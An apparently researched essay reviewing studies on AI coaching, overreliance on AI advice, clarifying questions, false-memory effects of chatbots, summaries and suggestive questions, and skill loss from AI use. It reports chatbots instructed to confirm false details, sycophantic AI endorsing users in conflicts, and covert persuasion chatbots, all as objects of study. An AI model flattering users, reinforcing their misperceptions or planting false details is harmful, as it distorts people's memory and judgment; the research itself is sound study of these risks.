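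Whether this does any harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which clarifying questions are meant to reduce. If an assistant that asks nothing gives 20 flawed answers in 100, people accept about 8 of them at the rates in the table. If the assistant asks questions and gives only 15 flawed answers, people still accept about 8. The questions must therefore prevent at least a quarter of the flawed answers before people accept fewer of them. The experiment couldn't show whether they do, because the researchers fixed the number of flawed plans in advance.

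People who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept a flawed plan when the flaw was in a part the questions had touched on. They accepted 60% of these plans and named the error in 23%. When the flaw was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%. That 43% is close to the 39% accepted by people who had answered no questions, so most of the extra acceptance came from flaws in the parts the assistant had asked about.

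Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. Once someone has answered a question and seen the answer reflected in the plan, that part of the decision may feel settled. Or the paragraph may suit the person's taste so well that they skim it. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant both asked questions and adapted to the answers. People who had answered questions felt better understood by the assistant (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7).

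Some separate evidence suggests that tailoring matters. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's own circumstances and values, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. No ranking was objectively correct, so the people who reconsidered weren't missing an error. But people who heard the tailored arguments moved further towards the AI's view without rating it as any more correct or trustworthy.

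Trust didn't differ significantly in the experiment on clarifying questions either, so a company that surveys its users about trust could miss the change. More generally, Raees and Papangelis point out that trust ratings don't measure whether people rely on an AI at the right times.

People also sometimes accept errors they have noticed. Those who said afterwards that they had noticed the planted error had still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected a problem accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These figures rely on participants' memory, and the choices about the apartment and the lock had no real consequences for them. Still, a vague suspicion seems to make very little difference unless something prompts the person to follow it up.

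### Why this was not a test of coaching

The assistant in this experiment asked questions so that it could write an answer, and the problems began when people read it. If a coaching session ends with the team's own decision, the team has no recommendation to accept too quickly. The assistant also asked clarifying questions, which had people pick between two ready-made options, rather than reflective ones.

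The result is relevant to coaching once the coach writes something. In the after-action review of the late launch, the AI asks questions for an hour and then fills in its chart, where every box falls in an area the questions covered. If the effect carries over, the team will check the chart less carefully than it would check the same chart from an AI that had asked nothing.

### An AI that comments on the person's own reasoning

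The investment study by Reicherts and colleagues is closer to coaching, because ExtendAI commented on people's own written reasoning, while RecommendAI simply suggested funds.

People spent about 17 minutes on the task with ExtendAI, half of it writing, and 9 minutes with RecommendAI. They looked at about 20 of the 31 funds with ExtendAI and 13 with RecommendAI. They rated the work with ExtendAI as somewhat more demanding, at 57 compared with 53 on a standard workload questionnaire. More of them said they got new insights from RecommendAI (67%) than from ExtendAI (52%).

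ExtendAI's advantage was modest. The researchers judged portfolios by how widely people spread their money, which reduces risk. People added an average of 3 countries to their portfolios after using ExtendAI and 2.3 after using RecommendAI. They also divided their money more evenly among countries after using ExtendAI, but RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

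How people felt before and after seeing the results is more relevant to overreliance. With RecommendAI, 86% felt confident in their decisions, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues think the drop may reflect a form of overreliance, and one participant admitted to following RecommendAI's suggestions "without thinking too much about it". Another explanation they offer is that people felt less ownership of decisions the AI had suggested and blamed it when things went badly.

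*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites research by Fernandes and colleagues in which using language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. Most of them sent a single prompt without following it up.

In Reicherts and colleagues' study, several participants found ExtendAI's comments easier to verify because they were attached to reasoning the participants had just done themselves. One described skim-reading RecommendAI's output but reading ExtendAI's feedback carefully. This suggests how writing first might help people catch more errors, but the study can't show that it does because the researchers planted none.

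Writing first also had a drawback. People who had already worked out a strategy tended to dismiss comments that went against it, including sensible ones about spreading their money more widely. Others looked for sentences that confirmed their plan. One participant said an AI that confirmed their thinking would make them overconfident.

### Explanations turned into questions

The idea that an AI should ask instead of tell owes much to *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people had no help, some saw an AI's explanation, and some saw the relevant information phrased as a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of the statement that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed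 another after losing. The AI asked, in effect, whether one player's aggression is evidence about everybody who plays.

People spotted flawed statements more accurately when the AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations or no help. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

But the AI in this experiment was always correct, and the flaws were in the statements. The experiment shows that a question can give people a good hint, but it didn't test whether they catch an AI's mistakes. If the AI had misjudged a sound statement, its question might have led people to see a flaw that wasn't there.

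Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them on their actual users. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's trust fell after they saw AI-generated questions beside a recommendation, while their view of the AI's accuracy hardly changed. Tests need to measure more than such attitudes, because lower trust is useful only if people become more sceptical of the wrong recommendations. If they become equally sceptical of all of them, they will reject good advice too.

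### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that stop people from accepting an AI's suggestion without thinking, for instance by making them commit to their own answer before they see the suggestion. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing this line of research, concludes that such features reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. However, people often found the designs that worked best frustrating or cumbersome.

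Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about work an AI had already done. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to pick out the assumptions behind each step of the plan from options that included a false one. Another group had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a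 fourth answered none.

People who had looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who had answered what-if questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order reversed. People who had looked for assumptions then had less than half the odds of judging correctly compared with people who had answered no questions.

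These results can't support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively. The safer reading is that a question's wording matters and that designers can't yet predict which wording will help. Users can't either, since the participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

Thinking first can also make people reject correct advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions about long texts after being shown an AI's top two answers. Sometimes a suggestion led them to notice a detail they had missed and correct themselves. On other questions of the same type, they seem to have formed a strong opinion on their first reading, and they overrode the AI when it was right. Investors who held on to their strategies behaved similarly.

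### Making errors easier to check

People miss the AI's errors partly because checking takes effort. Across five studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the problem from scratch. People who skip a check that takes a lot of work may be making a sensible choice about their time, even if they sometimes miss an error.

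In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Checking was easy because two documents behind the verdict were one click away on the same screen. People said these documents were the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation. They used the documents less when the AI gave a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation looked weak. In early trials, some people became so absorbed in the evidence that they ignored the AI, and the researchers had to redesign the task.

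People check much less often when they have to follow a link to another site. Warren and colleagues mention earlier research in which participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time.

A coach could apply this simply by showing the team's own words next to each entry in its chart of the late launch. The entry "No one owned the security review" would appear beside what the engineer had said, and the tester would see that her remark about the weekly meeting was missing. If the coach explained the entries in a tidy paragraph instead, the team might feel less need to check them.

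### Does a person improve on the AI at all?

Even if people catch some errors, they may introduce others by rejecting good advice. To find out whether a person adds anything overall, researchers have to compare the results of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with an AI outperformed people without one by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of cases the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, so almost all of these experiments tested AI as an adviser.

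One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the AI's results worse with the hotel reviews, but with the birds they corrected its errors and also learned from it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Their averages fit this explanation. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

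People catch an AI's errors best in tasks where they could outperform it, and there are fewer such tasks every year. This is a problem for anyone who wants a person to act as a safeguard against a very capable AI.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its experiments from 2022 and 2023, so the loss seemed to be disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers, and found the loss again (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without. But the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

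AI agents found, read and coded the papers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included how the AI performed on its own, and the experiments that measured this may not be typical. Even so, the same pattern appears in two analyses of almost entirely different experiments.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. Students more often went wrong by ignoring a correct suggestion (46 conversations) than by following an incorrect one (13). In another 66, they followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. The small number of students misled by incorrect suggestions doesn't show that students were good at catching errors, because ChatGPT may have made few.

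The planted-error experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *f* in the break-even equation, the share of bad recommendations that people follow. The share was 39% without questions and 52% with them, not far from the invented figure of one half used earlier. The experiment gives no figure for *r*, the share of good recommendations that people reject in favour of a wrong choice, because people who asked for changes to a correct plan often preferred something else. Both *f* and *r* will vary with the task, the person and how much effort checking takes.

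### What the comparison leaves out

Feedback seems to help people learn when to overrule an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the original analysis. When people saw the AI's explanations and also found out how their decisions had turned out, the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI, but with explanations alone it tended to do worse than the better of the two. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in other ways, but it makes sense, since people have to find out which explanations were wrong to learn which to believe. A team that reviews one late launch gets little of this feedback and may never learn whether it picked the right cause.

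Dividing the work may also help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A coaching session also divides the work, with the AI running the process and the team supplying the content. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is exploratory, and the benefit could come from other features of the same experiments.

Both analyses also need a score for the AI alone, because they measure whether a person improves on it. That score is easy to get for a question about an export licence, but there is none for the late launch, because an AI without the team would not know what the tester noticed in January. The finding that a person often makes a strong AI's results worse is therefore good evidence against adding a reviewer to an accurate adviser, but very little evidence about whether a team should do its own after-action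 review.

Medical self-assessment lies between these cases. The AI has most of the medical knowledge, but only the patient knows the symptoms. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked members of the public to read descriptions of a medical problem and decide what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used a chatbot, and the others used whatever sources they liked. The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, but people who used the same chatbots did much worse, and no better than the other group.

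Much of the trouble arose in the conversation, where people left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. The models were from 2024, and current ones ask for missing information more readily. A few clarifying questions about symptoms would probably have prevented some of these failures. Such questions might also make people check the answer less, but a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter could still be better off with them.

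### Which questions make people check more carefully

Whether a question raises or lowers scrutiny seems to depend largely on where the person has to look to answer it. "Do you want to fit the lock yourself?" makes the person think about their own wishes. The AI then includes their reply in its plan, which makes the plan look familiar and settled. To answer "Which of your requirements does this plan miss?", the person has to check the plan against their list. Zheng and colleagues propose asking this second kind of question after the AI's answer to counter the effect they found, but they have not tested this.

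For the coach's chart, a good closing question might be "Which reason that someone gave today is missing here?" The wording implies that something is missing, so people have to search the chart before they can answer. They could much more easily answer "Does this look right?" without reading it.

Asking people to commit to a view before they see advice usually makes them harder to mislead, but it can also make them harder to correct. The trade-off is worthwhile when the AI is often wrong and the person knows the subject, but not when the person is guessing, for example about export rules. There is no good evidence so far that what-if questions help. *Questions* (2025) sorts Socratic questions into types for a "reflection machine" that would challenge people's decisions. These give designers many other options to try, but each type would still need testing.

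None of these experiments measured how closely people examine a coach's questions. If an AI asks, "Why did nobody plan for the security review?" when someone did plan for it but the plan was late, the team may start explaining a failure that never happened. The closest evidence, from the experiment by Danry and colleagues, is not encouraging. People did better because they followed the AI's questions to the answers they suggested, and this led them to the correct answer only because the AI was always right.

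## Can an AI's questions steer the person?

An AI coach can influence a decision without recommending anything or getting a fact wrong. It can do this through the subjects it chooses to raise, the assumptions in its questions, the way it writes the summary, and the answers it praises or agrees with. Psychologists have studied suggestive questions for fifty years, but there is much less evidence about the other three, and most of it comes from AI that wasn't coaching anyone.

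### Which questions the AI asks

Suppose the coach asks the team ten questions about its late launch, and seven concern the security review because the product manager mentioned it first. The team will probably end up with a detailed account of the security review and very little about whether the launch date was realistic. Each question may be neutral and each answer true, so checking the answers won't reveal the problem. To find it, somebody has to think of the questions the coach didn't ask.

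Human facilitators can also steer people with their questions, but an AI's habits depend partly on its instructions, which designers can change. *LLMREI* (2025) tested an AI that interviews people about software they want built. With a short prompt rather than a longer one, the AI more often asked questions that introduced new ideas, such as whether the client would like appointment reminders or a loyalty programme.

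Such suggestions can be useful in that kind of interview, since the client may have forgotten about reminders. But in a review of a late launch, they would give the team possible causes before anyone had named one. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry most about ideas an AI offers early, while people's own understanding is still vague. They have no data on AI, but they cite earlier research in which people working together risked fixing on one person's insight before examining it properly.

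### What a question takes for granted

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher estimates when the question used the words "smashed into" instead of "hit."

Loftus also worked on a version with chatbots. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and then randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group had no questioning. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One of these mentioned a camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

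One group answered these questions on a form and another in a chat with a fixed script. The last group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot, which the researchers had told to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. Everyone then answered questions about what the video had shown, and most did so again a week later.

| Group | False details "remembered" soon afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
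| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five planted details, so the average person in the last group accepted 1.8 of them soon after the chat.

When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the last chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. No sensible company would build a coach like that, but a coach could easily ask a question with a false premise by accident, so the scripted chatbot is the better comparison. The scripted chatbot's questions alone account for 16 of the 26 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot was not statistically significant, so the wording of the questions seems to matter more than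 whether a chatbot asks them.

Chan and colleagues also report that people who had talked to the confirming chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had answered no questions. But the confidence score seems to count anyone without a false memory as zero, so a group with more false memories would score higher even if the people in it were no more confident.

The figure in the top row also rose by the second test. By then, the people in that group had met the false details once, in the first round of memory questions. The researchers suggest that people may have confused what they saw with what they later heard or imagined. If so, merely asking whether something happened can affect what a person later remembers.

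For the late launch, a risky question would be "Who decided in January to push the security review back?" when nobody had decided that. The product manager may search her memory for a decision and find something that resembles one. Her team has advantages that the participants lacked, including a calendar, old messages and one another, but these help least with things nobody wrote down or said aloud.

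*The misinformation effect* (2026) reports that the classic finding held up in new online experiments, but that part of it is explained by demand effects, where people give the answer they think the researcher wants. This is only partly reassuring for a company, because an employee who says what the coach seems to expect still puts a false cause on the chart, even if she remembers the events correctly.

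Changing a detail in someone's memory is also easier than planting a memory of a whole event. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of a 2023 study that tried to make people remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children. None of the participants formed a fully false memory. A loaded question might therefore change who the team thinks knew about the delay, but it probably won't make them remember a meeting that never happened.

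Good questions can help people remember an event later. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked mock witnesses straightforward questions ten minutes after an event. When interviewed a week later, they recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 38.2 for people who had not been questioned earlier, and did not make significantly more errors. People who had first answered a human interviewer's questions did about as well as the chatbot group.

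A team can start using an AI coach on the afternoon of the launch, while a trained facilitator might not be free for two weeks. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the coach asking what happened without supplying any of the answer.

### What the summary keeps

If nobody notices that the coach's chart leaves out the tester's reason for the delay, the chart may change what the team later remembers.

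In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found that most of the video summaries they had language models write left out the central event. They also showed people a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian, followed by an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), accuracy on the memory test was 84% with the accurate summary and 45% with the misleading one. These people had seen the accident themselves, so they were in the same position as a team reading a chart about its own project.

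An earlier experiment found a stronger effect from conversation than from summaries. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary increased them too, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

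This experiment comes from largely the same team as the robbery study, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent replication would be. The misleading chatbots in both studies were also instructed to mislead, whereas an ordinary coach that makes a mistake will usually make it once and not defend it for the rest of the session.

The order in which people see information also affects their judgments. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge products such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when it came first. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

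If this carries over to project reviews, the team is in a fairly good position, because its members hear one another for an hour before they see the chart. Their director is in a worse position, because the takeaway document will be the first account she gets and may be the only one she reads. In this experiment, negative summaries also swayed people more than positive ones, which is worrying when the document suggests that someone kept quiet about a delay.

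### Praise and agreement

Suppose the product manager says that the security review took too long, and the coach replies, "That's a very clear diagnosis. How could you speed it up?" The engineer, who was about to explain that the review took its usual three weeks, now has to contradict both the product manager and the coach.

Agreement is more dangerous when the coach hears only one side. For example, the product manager might use the coach alone to prepare for a difficult conversation with the engineer, whom she suspects of hiding the delay.

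Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when an AI sides with the user in a conflict with someone else. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who dealt with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

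The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The researchers treat this as a possible explanation, since they found it in an exploratory analysis. It suggests that a coach could ask, "How would the engineer describe what happened?" without knowing who is right. But the AIs in these experiments gave advice rather than coaching, so nobody knows yet how much such a question would help.

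### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often an AI distorts people's judgment in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It examined whether the conversation could give users a false picture of reality, and whether users were handing over their moral judgments or personal actions, such as deciding what to write to a partner.

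A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on each of the three, using a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of human graders', but it could still have disagreed with them often about whether a case was mild or moderate.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the person's picture of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But counting moderate cases too, the researchers found at least one of the three problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

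Most of these figures describe a risk of harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

When Claude distorted reality, it did so more often by agreeing with something the user already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. The belief was most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. The product manager's suspicion about the engineer is this kind of belief.

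In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret, but still above average when people had apparently adopted a false belief. A company that chooses its AI coach by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one that agrees too much.

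Under the grading scheme, helping users clarify their own values, which is most of what a good coach does, counts as harmless. But failing to challenge a user's misperception counts as a moderate distortion of reality. A coach that only asks questions and never contradicts anyone could therefore score well for how it handles users' values but still be marked down for leaving their misperceptions unchallenged.

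### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If this kind of hidden influence were powerful, an AI that used it deliberately should be able to change people's minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

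Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can gradually change people's politics through passing remarks. It is also mildly reassuring about coaching, because a coach with a slight bias isn't trying to persuade anyone. Other research supports this. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots shifted opinions when they were instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only gave information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders came largely from supplying more information more quickly, and a coach that asks one short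 question at a time gives up most of that advantage.

But a coaching session could be more influential than the covert chatbot, because a team may start its review with no idea why the launch was late, whereas people often have a settled view on economic policy. The coach's questions are also all about the launch, while the covert chatbot could address the policy only when it came up. In this respect, the session is more like the openly persuasive conversation, in which people also concentrated on one subject.

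Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users to sit through open persuasion. But an employer can come fairly close by requiring staff to complete a coaching session. The experiment also measured opinions about a policy, so it doesn't rule out effects on what people remember or which cause they write down.

### Designing a coach that steers less

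The simplest safeguard is neutral wording. Guidelines for interviewing child witnesses favour open requests. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* gives "Tell me what happened" as an example, and explains that closed questions can create false memories by suggesting an answer. For the late launch, "What happened with the security review?" is safer than "Why did nobody plan the security review?" A designer could have a second AI model check each question before the team sees it and reject any that assumes something nobody has said.

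A coach has to choose what to ask about, and that choice can steer the person even when the questions are worded neutrally. Near the end, the coach can at least ask, "What mattered that we haven't talked about?"

Having several participants also helps, as when the engineer corrected the product manager. This helps more if everyone types their own account before the discussion starts. Then the coach's reaction to the first answer can't influence the others, and a junior tester doesn't have to speak after her manager. In a one-to-one session, nobody else is there to object, so the coach should say plainly that it has heard only one side.

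Limiting the summary to people's own words prevents the coach from inventing a cause, which the Mollicks' premortem prompt is also meant to prevent. But the coach can still quote the engineer and leave out the tester. Exact quotes also make it easier to tell who said what. The tester may be happy for her colleagues to know that she saw the delay coming, but not want the director to read it.

Finally, the coach can keep a record of where each idea came from:

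| Idea | Who raised it first |
|---|---|
| The security review started only when the code was finished | Engineer |
| The weekly meeting covered only new features | Tester |
| Nobody was in charge of the security review | Engineer |
| Appoint a security lead for every release | AI, in the takeaway document |

A record of who first raised each idea is more reliable than asking people afterwards what influenced them, since Wang and colleagues found that people often underestimate the effect of an AI summary. The record has to attribute ideas that first appeared in the coach's questions to the coach. Otherwise, if the coach asked "Would it have helped to book the review at the design stage?" and somebody said yes, the idea would be recorded as the team's. The record can't show what the coach never asked about.

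A provider could test for steering before selling the coach. It could invent a project with a fixed set of facts and run the review many times with simulated team members. In some runs the product manager would speak first and blame the security review, and in others the tester would speak first and blame the weekly meeting. If the cause on the chart is usually the one the first speaker blamed, the coach is amplifying that person's opinion.

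## Do people keep and build their own skill?

Advocates of coaching say that people stay good at what they do for themselves, and that an AI that gives them finished answers erodes their ability. Testing this requires measuring both how well people do with the AI and how well they do later without it, because one can improve while the other gets worse.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, mention two earlier studies in which the benefit of using AI disappeared when people worked without it. In one, generative AI helped people write better Facebook posts and performance reviews, but they did no better on later tasks they did alone. In the other, consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not without it, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Neither study shows that people's skills eroded, which would mean they ended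 up less able than if they had never used the AI.

### Hints and answers in school mathematics

The best-known evidence of such harm comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (*PNAS*, 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on their own and took a closed-book exam with problems much like the practice ones.

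The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only notes and a textbook, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version of that chatbot instructed to give hints and hold back the answer. The scores below are estimates that adjust for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| | Notes and textbook | Plain chatbot | Chatbot limited to hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with any AI | 28% | 42% | 65% |
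| Exam score, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Students who got hints more than doubled the textbook group's practice score, but their exam results were no different from the textbook group's. Hints therefore avoided the harm, which supports the claim that guidance preserves ability, but they didn't build any extra ability.

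Teachers had also given the hint version the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes. The plain version had to work out the solutions itself and was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers, so students may simply have learned wrong methods from it.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether the plain chatbot's errors explained its users' lower exam scores. On problems where the chatbot often made logical errors, its users did much worse in practice but not significantly worse on the matching exam problem. The researchers conclude that the main trouble was students using the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?" A current model would solve nearly all of these problems correctly, but that would only make it a more reliable source of answers for students who use it this way.

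The students misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the hints wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A company that asks its staff whether an AI coach has improved their judgment may also get overly positive answers.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among adults. They had 52 software developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested their ability to understand the concepts, read the code and find bugs in it.

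Developers who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the others about 65%. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67%, but the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to it. But it did help people finish, as all 26 developers with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

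The gap was widest on the questions about bugs. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them to debug. This gap is a problem if people are expected to catch an AI's mistakes, because checking AI-written code requires the same skill.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

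| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find or check for bugs again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
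| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people without any AI, and they were quick. That result favors coaching more than the last row does. The two people in that row got the complete code first and still learned the most. They started out working much like the people who had the AI write everything, but then used the AI to check their own understanding.

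These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so it isn't clear that the others would have learned more by doing the same. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people can hand them a task without thinking much about what to ask.

### The contrary result from cover letters

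*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people learned more with an AI that did the work for them. The AI instantly rewrote each person's cover letter, so despite the paper's title, it was not a coach in the sense used here.

In the first of three experiments, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more". The researchers then randomly assigned them to improve a badly written cover letter with the AI tool, improve it alone, or skip the practice. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

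People who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, and they reported making less effort. But their later letters, written without AI, were better by 0.38 standard deviations. In another test a day later, the gap was 0.41, which puts the average person who practised with AI ahead of about two-thirds of those who practised alone. Yet when the researchers described the experiment to 150 others, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

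GPT-4o graded the letters, and its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the two raters agreed with each other. This is some evidence that it did not favour people who had learned from an AI. When other people compared pairs of letters and picked the applicant they would rather interview, they also slightly favoured the AI group. They picked its letters 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the letters of people who had practised alone.

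In a second experiment, 2,997 participants revised a practice letter with the AI tool, with Google Search, or with comments and a rewritten version from professional editors who had 25 years of experience on average. On a new letter without help, the AI group outperformed the Google group by 0.46 standard deviations and the editors' group by 0.20. People choosing whom to interview saw no difference between the AI group and the editors' group, so the advantage over the editors may not matter much in practice.

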